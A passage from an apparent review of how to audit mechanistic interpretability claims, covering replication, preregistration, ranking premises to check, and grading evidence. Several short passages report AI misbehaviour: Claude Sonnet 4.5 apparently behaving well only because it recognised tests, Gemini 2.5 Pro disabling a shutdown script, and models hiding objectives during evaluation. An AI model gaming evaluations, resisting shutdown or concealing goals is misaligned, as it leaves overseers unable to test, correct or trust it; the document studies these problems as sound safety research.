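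The published answers may also be wrong. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent did not consistently find that behaviour. When the researchers checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label might still suit the head's role in IOI prompts, but an agent could reasonably question it and would lose marks for doing so.

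As a partial remedy, Haklay and colleagues propose testing whether components with similar descriptions can replace each other in the network, which requires no published answer. Another option is to test the agent on findings too recent for it to have seen. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) includes a circuit from a paper published after the reported training cutoff of the commercial models it tests. It finds that stronger models usually propose well-grounded hypotheses but often fail to test them properly, because their plans are incomplete or their code breaks.

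### A programme for replicating safety research

Lan and colleagues note that Second Look Research aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and other AI safety research in one place. In summer 2026 it ran a fellowship for this work. Many of its most interesting results came from repeating experiments on newer models. For example, Google's results on whether one can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning still held for GPT-5.5, which is more capable than the models Google tested. This finding is about behaviour, and we can't assume it will hold for later models either.

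When the fellows tried to use other people's code, some of it was incomplete, some used different settings from the paper, and some had never been released. A difference in settings is the hardest to notice, because the program still runs and produces plausible numbers.

Once someone has repaired the code, and not counting the labour of the original replication, running a study on a new model costs between nothing and $5,000, depending on the study. Writing up the results can take longer than the engineering. Second Look Research therefore planned to concentrate on studies it had already replicated, and to start with one part-time undergraduate.

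### Whether the known failures are a fair sample

These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate for interpretability because they aren't a random sample. The group-operations networks received so much attention partly because the mathematics of the task is fully understood. AI agents produced two thirds of the projects in the MechEvalAgent study. Second Look Research has focused on influential papers.

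The likely biases could make failures look either more or less common than they are. Researchers may prefer to recheck results they already doubt, which would inflate the failure rate. But papers with complete, working code are the easiest to recheck, and they may be more careful than average, which would lower it. Many replications also don't appear in published papers, and successful ones may be the least visible because they give researchers little to write about.

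Transparent Replications, a project in psychology, avoids part of this problem by randomly choosing recent papers from leading journals. It gives each paper separate ratings for whether its materials are available, whether its findings replicate, and whether it would leave readers with an accurate impression. Interpretability researchers could do the same, and could include papers that lack usable code but count them separately from papers whose results failed to replicate. Even a small sample would help, though with a wide margin of error. If 12 of 30 randomly chosen findings failed to replicate, the estimated failure rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 59%.

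## Fixing predictions before the experiment

People who replicate a study can find that its result doesn't hold up, but they usually can't tell how many other analyses the original researchers tried first. To address this, researchers can pre-register a study by publishing their predictions, methods and pass marks before it begins. Readers can later compare the plan with the paper.

### What a registered plan can and cannot prevent

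Suppose researchers patch an attention head and find that the probability of the right answer changes but the logit difference hardly moves. If they report only the probability, readers will see a clear effect and won't know about the other measurement. Researchers can also choose the hypothesis or the threshold after seeing the results. They might present a surprise as something they expected, or decide that 0.6 is a high correlation once they have obtained 0.62. Honest researchers can do all of this, because each choice can seem reasonable at the time.

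*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can change a result. The experiment tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Someone could have picked three models that happened to agree and called the finding robust. This experiment measured behaviour, but Mahale's circuits varied with the settings in much the same way.

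A registered plan fixes these choices, or at least exposes later changes to them, but it doesn't make them good choices. If researchers register a plan to test a lie detector using lies that all follow an instruction to deceive, the detector could pass by recognising the instruction. Following the plan exactly would not reveal the mistake, because the plan and the analysis rest on the same wrong premise.

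### Predictions about mazes and web logs

In June 2026 a researcher reported an attempt to register predictions about when transformers encode the state of the world behind their training data. Earlier work had found that a transformer trained on Othello moves tracks the board, which a probe can read from its activations. The researcher proposed as a general rule that the residual stream contains a feature if and only if predicting the next token requires it. The rule implies that unnecessary features should be absent, which gives experiments a useful way to refute it.

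Some evidence already fitted the hypothesis. In a model trained on Bach, a probe could barely detect the beat within the measure, which the model doesn't need to predict the next pitch. But the researcher had interpreted that result after seeing it. To test the hypothesis properly, the researcher chose two new kinds of data and committed written predictions to a public code repository, on 27 May for mazes and on 31 May for the 1995 logs of a NASA web server. The researcher generated or downloaded the data and trained the models only after committing the predictions.

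The measure was

*gap = probe accuracy on the trained model − probe accuracy on an untrained model*

and a gap of at most 0.10 counted as absence. To predict the next step through a maze, a model should need the current cell and the goal but not the starting cell. Late in the path, however, a probe identified the starting cell with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the trained model and 0.05 in the untrained one. The gap was 0.152, so the prediction failed.

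The researcher then weakened the rule by adding a second mechanism, "carry-through". Attention copies information forward from distinct positions in the input, so a feature that sits at such a position may persist whether or not the model needs it. Features that the model would have to compute should still be absent if they are unnecessary. The web logs tested both halves of this revised claim:

| Feature | Prediction | Gap | Outcome |
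|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: starting cell | Absent | 0.152 | Failed |
| Web logs: size category of the first request | Present | 0.168 | Held |
| Web logs: number of large responses so far | Absent | 0.291, or 0.220 after a control | Failed |

The plan did not include the control in the last row. The number of large responses tends to rise during a session, so a probe could estimate it from token position alone, and the trained model represented position more sharply than the untrained one. The researcher therefore ran the probe at a single fixed position and, separately, removed the part of the count that position could predict. The gap stayed above 0.10 in both checks, and the stricter one gave 0.220.

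Researchers can use controls added after seeing the data to explain away a failed prediction. This control could have rescued the prediction by showing that the probe was only detecting position, and readers would then have had reason to ask how many other controls the researcher had tried. Because the result went against the researcher's hypothesis, there is little reason for suspicion.

The remaining claim, carry-through, is that features at distinct input positions tend to persist. The researcher gave it about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test, and wondered whether it merely restates the fact that the residual stream carries information forward. The report counts two successes out of two for carry-through, but the maze result had suggested the idea and so can't confirm it, which leaves one successful prediction.

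Registration did not settle whether these were good tests of the original rule. The starting cell might help a model that solves mazes imperfectly, if routes tend to lead away from the start. Models trained on real logs also had nearly the same perplexity, a measure of prediction error, as models trained on shuffled logs, so it is unclear how much they had learned about the order of requests. The rule is about what prediction requires, so testing it requires models that have learned to predict. The study is still informative, because without the dated files it would have been easy to present carry-through as the original hypothesis.

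### Predict, intervene, validate

A more elaborate procedure comes from Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Bugaud tried it on Elman networks, a simple type of recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a short list of numbers as it goes. The proposed mechanism involves dimensions of that list that do not vary with the input. The procedure has three stages:

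1. Predict. The researcher derives a prediction from the mechanism that could turn out false, registers the test for it, and only then generates the test data. On 300 new models, Bugaud's predictions had an AUROC of 0.97. At the registered cutoff, precision was 97.8% and recall 92.0%.
2. Intervene. The researcher changes the relevant weights or holds activations at fixed values, with controls for other explanations, and checks whether larger interventions have larger effects. All 393 of Bugaud's operations on the weights disrupted the proposed mechanism.
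3. Validate. The researcher tests whether the claim itself, and not just the model, holds outside the original conditions, without adjusting any settings. It held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale.

Bugaud also reports that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. Reporting these failures is as useful as reporting the successes, because a reader who saw only the two that passed could not correct for the number of attempts. Even with perfect scores across the 160 cases, the true failure rate could be up to about 1.9% at 95% confidence, assuming the cases were independent.

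The procedure suits claims about a whole population of models, and small recurrent networks take so little compute that researchers can train hundreds of them. Nobody can train 300 new copies of a leading language model to test one explanation. For a claim about a single model, researchers would have to use new prompts instead of new models.

### Preparing for either result

Mahale's study of the IOI circuit shows one way to register predictions about a single language model. Mahale fixed the decision rules on 6 August 2026 and marked the plan with a dated tag in a public repository before starting the main run. The plan came with two draft abstracts, one for each possible outcome, so that Mahale could not present either outcome as a surprise. Mahale recorded every deviation in an append-only log, along with its date and whether it was decided on before or after seeing the result it affected.

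Some decisions made the paper less tidy. Mahale did not repair the search objective that crashed, because the paper was testing the software as published. When one method of calculating confidence intervals proved invalid for some results, Mahale reported those results without intervals rather than choose a new method after seeing the numbers. Mahale also rejected one of the three registered hypotheses, that claims from real and random circuits would be equally stable.

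That comparison also shows the limits of planning an analysis in advance. It pooled circuits of all sizes, which made real circuits look less stable than random ones. Among circuits of equal size, real circuits were more stable. The misleading comparison stayed in the paper because it was registered, and Mahale was right to report it along with the unplanned analysis that explained it.

Researchers generally don't see departing from a plan as misconduct. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) surveyed 519 researchers in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, and most thought that authors should be free to deviate as much as they like if they document and explain the changes. In their own paper, Imai and colleagues label every statistical test that was not in the plan "unregistered exploratory".

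### When a result misses the pass mark

A numerical pass mark is most useful when a result falls just short, since that is when researchers are most tempted to move it. In May 2026, McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reported four such tests of an explanation of a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets:

| Comparison | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the proposed algorithm and the model (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
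| Weights of the specification and the model (mean squared difference) | Below 0.001 | 0 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Predicted and measured effects of ablation (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

McCann recorded the first-row result, 1.74 times the limit, as a near miss and traced most of it to positions where the model is uncertain between neighbouring nesting depths.

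The three passes mean very little, as McCann acknowledges. The specification was an annotated copy of the trained model, so its weights were bound to match. McCann originally planned to predict the effects of patching with a quick approximation, but its correlation with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five networks. McCann replaced it with a method that must mathematically agree with the measurements, apart from small numerical errors, so the unchanged pass mark of 0.99 no longer tested the explanation. McCann discloses these changes but elsewhere calls a change to a training penalty the project's only deviation from the original plan. A deviation log like Mahale's would probably have prevented that inconsistency.

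The tests became meaningful when McCann applied them to networks trained with other random seeds. The correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69. This clear failure led to a new hypothesis that such networks hold the same information in rotated coordinates. McCann then examined nine Pythia models. At most layers, an autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess would. After a rotation fitted to the two models, the autoencoder recovered 85–99% of the variance. This supports the new hypothesis, but a null control weakens this evidence. In the bracket model, rotated activations scored 97–99%, while random noise with the same averages and correlations scored 94–98%.

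In August, Xun (2026) reported in *Causal Structure Is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* on language models built with memory slots, each assigned to one type of evidence. Xun tested whether training with type labels makes a model send evidence to the matching slots, and measured how much information the choice of slot gives about the evidence type, beyond what chance would produce. A mean of at least 0.10 would count as a strong effect. The smaller model's mean was 0.0998, and Xun recorded it as moderate.

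In the larger model, the labelled networks passed but a control failed. The control networks, trained without labels, were supposed to show no organisation, meaning a z-score (distance from chance in standard deviations) between −2 and 2, but one scored 2.38. The registered rules required Xun to suspend the claim and investigate. Xun then tested whether labels increase organisation, instead of whether unlabelled networks show none. Five of the six comparisons reached the required z-score of 3, but the last reached 2.68, so the claim failed again.

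The rules allowed one larger replication, with no changes to the thresholds and no second attempt. Xun used new networks and four times as many queries, and all nine criteria passed. The replication supports a weaker claim than the original one. Its unlabelled controls scored 7.58 and 10.88, far outside the range that the first version had required. Part of the rise in z-scores comes from the larger sample, which roughly halves the noise. An additional control outside the criteria scored 2.21 in one comparison, which Xun reported but did not count. The rules did not prevent the question from changing, but a reader can see when it changed and test the new version separately.

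### Evidence from psychology and economics

Other sciences have used registration for longer, and there is no comparable evidence on whether it improves interpretability research. For a Registered Report, the journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper before anyone has the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

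Registration alone may have much less effect. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 registered psychology studies, none of them Registered Reports, with similar unregistered ones. The proportion of positive results was 69% with registration and 68% without. Effect sizes were somewhat smaller in the registered studies, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The registered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116.

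The two papers counted results differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. One plausible reason for the contrast is that journals can still reject a registered study with a negative result, but they accept a Registered Report before its results are known. Researchers who choose to register may also differ from those who don't, so it is hard to attribute any of these differences to registration itself.

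The amount of detail in the plan seems to matter too. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 economics articles on randomised trials. They looked for p-hacking, which means choosing or adjusting analyses to reach statistical significance. One sign of it is an unusual number of results just past the threshold compared with just short of it. Registration alone made no detectable difference, but the 44 articles that had also registered a detailed analysis plan showed less p-hacking and publication bias, at least around the 5% threshold.

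For interpretability, this suggests that publicly registering "we will study the circuit for this task" would achieve little. A useful plan would name the prompts, metric, ablation method, controls and pass mark. Brodeur and colleagues warn, though, that the benefit might not persist if journals made plans compulsory. Reviewers also have to read the plans, and in the survey by Imai and colleagues, 70% of respondents said they check them at least some of the time when reviewing.

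### Registering exploratory work

Interpretability researchers often find things they didn't know to look for. Wang and colleagues, for example, could not have registered a prediction about backup name mover heads before discovering that such heads exist. If researchers could report only what they had predicted, Wang and colleagues would have had to omit one of their most useful findings.

Registration does not require such a rule. Researchers can explore freely, label the results as exploratory, and then test the most important ones on new data. For a circuit, this could work as follows:

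1. Search for the circuit and label its components using some of the prompt templates.
2. Fix the circuit, the labels, the metric and the pass mark, along with the result that would count against the explanation.
3. Run the test once on templates that played no part in the search, and report the outcome.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) follows this pattern for IOI. After exploratory work on GPT-2 small, the researchers prepared 24 prompts from eight templates whose opening clauses they had not used before. Before running the model on any of these prompts, they recorded a hash of the plan, prompts and scripts, which is a short code that would change if anyone edited the files. They based their conclusions on the eight templates rather than the 24 prompts, because the three prompts from each template share the same wording and are not independent tests.

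Wang and colleagues' experiment with the extra "Mary" would have been a good candidate for registration because it tested a consequence of an explanation they already had, and the expected direction was clear. With a dated prediction, readers would also know whether they had tested other consequences.

### Secret trial runs and arbitrary thresholds

A patching experiment on a small model can take minutes, so a researcher could run it, see the result and only then register a prediction. Vaccaro concludes that registration is needed when experiments cost almost nothing, because high costs no longer limit how many versions people can try. Some economists conclude that registration is pointless in that case. Releasing the code is not a substitute for registration, because it lets others reproduce only the version that the researchers chose to publish.

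Vaccaro proposes including the history of pilot tests in the registration, with the number of prompts and models the researchers tried and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. This helps honest researchers, who may otherwise forget how much they searched, but it won't stop someone who is willing to lie. Dated files won't either, because a hash shows only that a file has not changed, not that its author had yet to run the experiment. Peeking is harder if the experiment uses models or data that don't yet exist at registration, as in Bugaud's procedure. It would be safer still if someone else generated the test prompts after the plan was public.

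Researchers sometimes peek during a test, watching the results arrive and stopping when they look favorable. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a statistical method for intervention experiments that is meant to stay valid under such monitoring. This would address early stopping, but not a hypothesis or metric that the researchers chose after an undisclosed trial.

Another fair objection is that thresholds are arbitrary. In the world-state study, the maze prediction failed because its gap of 0.152 exceeded the limit of 0.10, but it would have held if the limit had been 0.16. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents researchers from choosing it to suit the result, but doesn't give it any special meaning. They should therefore report the measured value as well as whether the prediction held, and explain where the threshold came from.

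A comparison with a deliberately damaged model makes McCann's near miss easier to interpret. On a smaller sample, the damaged model's outputs differed from the algorithm's about 977 times as much as the real model's did. Researchers could also use such a comparison, or the range of scores in untrained networks, to set a threshold before the experiment.

When several thresholds or methods are equally defensible, researchers can register all of them and a rule for combining the results. Mahale did this with thousands of combinations of settings. A smaller study might use three ablation methods and require the finding to hold under each, so that researchers couldn't report only the most favourable result.

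## Deciding which premises to check first

Researchers who register a plan still have to decide which checks to include. Testing all seven premises in several ways is more than most projects can afford, since some tests take minutes and others require training a new model. Three quantities help them choose:

- how much of the claim falls if the premise is false
- how likely the premise is to be false
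- how much the check costs

### Assumption checks in intelligence and planning

Intelligence analysts faced a similar problem. A CIA manager named MacEachin promoted "linchpin analysis", which required analysts to state the assumptions behind their arguments. According to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023), the plain wording was meant for colleagues who disliked academic terms such as "hypotheses".

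The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a 2009 handbook, describes a related method called the key assumptions check. The main steps, according to the online summary *Key Assumptions Check*, are for analysts to write down their current judgment, list every stated or unstated premise that must be true for it to hold, and challenge each one. The check is most useful at the start of a project.

RAND, an American research organisation, developed a way of choosing among assumptions while helping the US Army with long-range planning. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) call an assumption important if an organisation would have to change its plans significantly were the assumption false. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event within the planning period would make it false.

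They identified 23 assumptions behind a draft Army doctrine, 15 explicit and eight implicit. One was that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. By their definition this assumption isn't important, because the Army would operate the same way if it fought alone. The implicit assumption that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the doctrine depended on them. Of the nine examples they printed, only the implicit ones were arguably important.

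In a 2002 book with the same title, Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing" and illustrates them with a dinner for two. The plan depends on the other person being free, which is a fairly safe assumption for a spouse's birthday but a vulnerable one for a first date.

There is little evidence that these methods improve people's conclusions. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that the agencies had hardly evaluated their techniques and that the few relevant studies had mixed results. In some experiments, appointing a devil's advocate made people more confident in the view they already held. In a small sample, reports that used structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, but this may be because more careful analysts are more likely to use the techniques. Dewar and colleagues admit that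 nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works.

### The arithmetic of an audit

Suppose a researcher claims that one autoencoder feature makes a chatbot refuse medical questions. The claim depends on four premises, and all the numbers here are invented:

| Premise | Chance that it is true | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The feature predicts refusals better than the best of many random directions | 0.95 | 0.5 hours |
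| The label "medical question" is right | 0.80 | 1 hour |
| The feature reappears when someone retrains the autoencoder | 0.70 | 10 hours |
| Ablating the feature changes nothing else that affects refusals | 0.90 | No further test available |

If the premises are independent, the chance that all four are true is

*0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 0.48*

Each premise is probably true, yet the claim as a whole is slightly more likely to fail than to hold.

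Now suppose that the audit stops as soon as any premise fails. The researcher should run the checks in order of

*chance of failure / cost*

This gives 0.20 for the label, 0.10 for the random directions and 0.03 for retraining. The researcher always pays for the label check, pays for the random directions only if the label passes, and retrains the autoencoder only if both have passed. The expected cost is

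*1 + (0.80 × 0.5) + (0.80 × 0.95 × 10) = 9.0 hours*

Checking the premises from most to least likely to fail would take about 11.0 hours on average. The saving is modest because there is a 76% chance that the researcher will have to retrain the autoencoder anyway.

To see why the rule works, consider two neighbouring checks. The first has failure chance *p* and takes time *c*, and the second has failure chance *q* and takes time *d*. Running them in this order takes *c + (1 − p)d* on average, and the reverse order takes *d + (1 − q)c*. This order is therefore faster whenever *p/c* is greater than *q/d*, and swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order saves time.

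The rule works with rough guesses. The label check stays first as long as its chance of failure is above 10%. Even if retraining were certain to fail, it would only tie with the half-hour check.

Not every failure is fatal, however. If the feature turns out to respond to health questions in general, the researcher can correct the label and keep most of the claim. When time is limited and failures do different amounts of damage, a reasonable rule is to rank the checks by

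*share of the claim lost × chance of failure / cost*

If a wrong label would invalidate only a quarter of the claim, the label's score falls from 0.20 to 0.05, and the check against random directions moves ahead of it. Researchers usually have to judge the share lost, but Mahale's ranking of analysis choices shows that they can sometimes measure how much a claim depends on each choice.

### Where the rule breaks down

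Premises are rarely independent. A badly trained autoencoder, for example, makes both a wrong label and an unstable feature more likely. Without independence, given the four chances in the table, the chance that the whole claim holds could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.70.

Tests can also give wrong results. Suppose the label check rejects 60% of wrong labels but also 10% of right ones. Of 100 labels like this one, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The check passes 72 right labels and 8 wrong ones, so a pass raises the chance that the label is right only from 80% to 90%. It rejects 12 wrong labels and 8 right ones, so 40% of its rejections are mistakes. A researcher who dropped the claim after one failed check would often discard a sound result, so it would be better to repeat the test in a different way first.

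When many papers share a premise, each team has a reason to leave the check to someone else. If 20 papers use the same autoencoder, retraining it takes ten hours in total, or half an hour per paper. Counting the time per paper raises the check's score from 0.03 to 0.60, well above that of any other check, but the team that does the work still spends all ten hours. The dispute over superposition concerns a shared premise, because much of the work on sparse autoencoders assumes it. Funders and large laboratories are better placed than individual authors to pay for such checks.

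The estimates are also weak, because nobody has a reliable failure rate for any of the seven premises. They are useful for deciding what to do next, but they shouldn't appear in a paper as the probability that its claim is true.

### Cheap checks that have exposed failures

Costs are easier to estimate, because earlier studies show what each check requires. For each premise, the table gives the cheapest check among the studies in the earlier sections that exposed a problem:

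| Premise | Check | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The units are real | Match the features of two existing autoencoders | 43% of the larger one's features had no close match in the smaller one (Leask and colleagues) |
| The labels are right | Try a few sentences with similar spellings | A "coffee" feature fired on "coffin" (Ronge and colleagues) |
| The probe reads what the model uses | Negate the test statements | A truth probe's accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41% (Levinstein and Herrmann) |
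| The intervention isolates a cause | Patch the whole layer as well as one direction | The direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%, but the whole layer slightly raised it (Makelov and colleagues) |
| No rival explanation fits as well | Score a smaller circuit | It was about 97% faithful, compared with 87% for the chosen one (Wang and colleagues) |
| The method finds nothing where nothing exists | Run the same probe on random networks | Probes for sentiment in BERT beat guessing in every layer but random networks in none (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*) |
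| The finding transfers | Mention "Mary" two more times | The circuit's logit difference was 259% of the model's (Nainani and colleagues) |

Most of these checks need only new test sentences or another run of an existing program, so a researcher could do several before training a new autoencoder. Failing a check is stronger evidence against a claim than passing is in its favor. For example, a probe that classifies negated sentences correctly may still be reading information the model never uses.

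### How the order depends on the use

For a scientific account of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, the first things to check are the component labels and rival explanations. If the name movers don't copy names, or a different algorithm fits equally well, the account is wrong. It can still be right about GPT-2 small if other models lack the circuit.

The order is different for a monitor. The most important premise is that its error rates hold for the replies it will check in use, so its developers should first test it on recent, labelled examples of those replies, and keep doing so. A rise in errors would be a warning sign, which Dewar calls a "signpost". He also recommends "hedging actions" that prepare for an assumption to fail, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down. For a monitor, a hedging action would be to have people read a random sample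 of the replies it did not flag.

For a regulatory filing, the main concern is whether another competent analyst would file the same claim, so checking rival explanations and the choice of settings becomes a higher priority. The priorities also depend on what the regulator wants to know. As Lan and colleagues note, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2023 that if they refuse someone credit because of their spending, they must identify the specific behaviour. An explanation that is right on average would not be enough, because the lender would need to show that the intervention isolates the cause in that applicant's case.

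Claims that a model lacks something harmful are the hardest to support. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks a hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

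For these claims, the most important thing to check is how much the method misses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an internal search would find 60% of such objectives without raising false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

*(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4.3%*

If the method can't detect objectives of that kind at all, the chance remains 10%, however many tests the model passes. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda suggested that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other methods. For a claim that something is absent, the main worry is the 10% of concepts the method never detects, because repeating the search would not reveal them.

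Researchers can estimate what a method misses by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a model trained to have a hidden goal. Seth and Sankarapu write that the teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data, but this comparison doesn't separate the value of the tools from that of the data. A planted goal may also be easier to find than one that arises during ordinary training.

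Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a developer would support a claim with three kinds of evidence:

- a probe with an AUROC of at least 0.95
- an ablation that changes the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations
- a comparison showing that the relevant direction or circuit appeared during safety training

An independent verifier would set these minimums in advance, repeat the work with a fixed amount of compute, and publish the result even if it was negative. They hope that agreement between the three will make up for the weaknesses of each.

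This would improve on a developer's unchecked statement, but the probe threshold gives limited protection. It is based on Apollo Research's deception probe, whose training examples apparently let it rely on the prompt instead of the answer. If all three kinds of evidence use the same flawed examples, they can agree and still be wrong. The pilot covers claims that a model reliably does something, such as refusing to help make biological weapons, but it does not directly address hidden objectives, where Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests weakest.

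### Practical success as a test

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind proposed a different approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They recommend measuring progress on a "proxy task", a test with an objective result that stands in for the real goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to that goal.

Their main example is Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method. The DeepMind team regrets spending much of 2024 trying to improve how accurately and sparsely its own autoencoders reconstructed activations, without knowing how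 low the error had to be for them to be useful.

The team also advises trying simple methods before complicated ones. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing its task took priority. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

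A practical task can test several premises at once. In the invented example, there is a 52% chance that at least one of the four premises is false. A two-hour task that failed whenever any of them was false would score 0.52/2, or 0.26, under the ranking rule and should come before all the other checks. Real tasks can succeed even when a premise is false. For example, a successful ROME edit is poor evidence of where the model stores the fact. If a task fails, the researcher still has to find out which premise caused the failure.

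The DeepMind team acknowledges that researchers can do well on a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. A lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team therefore recommends regularly asking how success on the proxy could fail to reflect progress toward the goal, and testing on different data. It also accepts predictions derived from an explanation as proxy tasks. Wang and colleagues' experiment with the extra "Mary" would qualify, so the pragmatic approach is closer to an audit of premises than it first appears.

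Lan and colleagues reply that even "it steers well" needs a definition, and that someone has to check whether the benchmark resembled real use. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the more basic objection that if interpretability has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever scores best on the metric, which may not be what produces understanding. One commenter on DeepMind's post similarly doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their discoveries. The DeepMind team concedes that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

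Practical success is a good early check for a tool, especially if the test data come from where people will use it. It is much weaker evidence for an explanation, unless the explanation predicts something that a rival explanation would not.

### Doubts about the whole approach

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott question whether a network works in ways people can understand, a premise that all seven take for granted. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. A model's weights can fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could condense its behaviour into a paragraph without losing the unusual cases where risks often arise.

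Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In one DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, researchers needed months to find the components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, and would reduce spending on mechanistic work.

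The argument about size is strong against the goal of explaining a whole model but weaker against a claim about one behaviour, which can be short without summarising everything else in the weights. The critics also make parts of the record sound worse than they are. They write that saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomised a model's layers. Adebayo and colleagues found this for Guided Backpropagation, but simple gradient maps did change.

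Representation engineering needs auditing too. Someone who amplifies an "honesty" direction still assumes that the label is right, that the change has no other important effects, and that it will work on new prompts. DeepMind's researchers agree that near-complete reverse engineering is still far off, but they have found partial understanding useful.

### Reporting the outcome

After an audit, researchers have to report how well the claim held up. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* uses five levels:

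| Verdict | Main evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A testable claim and at least one measurement | Sparse autoencoder features |
| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the mechanism affects the behaviour more than disrupting random components | The IOI circuit |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is also sufficient and specific to the behaviour | The Greater-Than circuit |
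| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the finding holds on other prompts or model sizes | Induction heads |
| Validated within scope | Every component has an explanation, and a new numerical prediction has come true | Modular addition in a toy model |

A claim can also be "underdetermined", if the evidence fits several explanations, or "disconfirmed".

Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* argues against combining the evidence into one score. A circuit with excellent causal evidence from one model could get the same score as one with moderate evidence from two model families, although a reader would follow them up differently. Each verdict therefore lists the strongest evidence, the weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope of the claim. For the IOI circuit, one gap is that nobody has established whether disabling it harms the IOI task much more than unrelated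 tasks.

Assigning the levels still requires judgment. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* puts the Greater-Than circuit one level lower than the table does. Induction heads rank near the top, but the simplest account of how they work did poorly under causal scrubbing, so a high rank for the general idea shouldn't carry over to every description of the mechanism.

The site also limits each verdict by its weakest type of evidence, so strong results in one area can't hide a serious problem in another. But under this rule, small doubts can add up without affecting the verdict. If a claim depends on ten independent premises, each 90% likely to be true, even the weakest looks safe, but the chance that all ten are true is only 35%.

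The claim-tracing software that Lan and colleagues propose would calculate a number using probabilistic soft logic, which gives each statement a truth value between 0 and 1 and connects statements with weighted rules. To judge whether a circuit is minimal, for example, a language model would extract the measured effect of removing each connection. The software would then estimate which connections are necessary and how close the circuit is to minimal, choosing values that violate the rules as little as possible. It could convert the result into a letter grade.

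In this kind of logic, the value of "A and B" is

*max(0, A + B − 1)*

With the same evidence, multiplying the four chances in the invented example gives 0.48, while treating them as truth values gives 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.90 − 3, or 0.35. Lan and colleagues would let researchers keep different lists of what a claim depends on. They also tried a simpler tool, in which a language model checks a written explanation against ten guidelines. A sample explanation of IOI met eight and failed the two on repeating the analysis with other seeds and on how the search broke ties. The tool looks for evidence on each point in the text, so an author could pass by describing a control that was never run.
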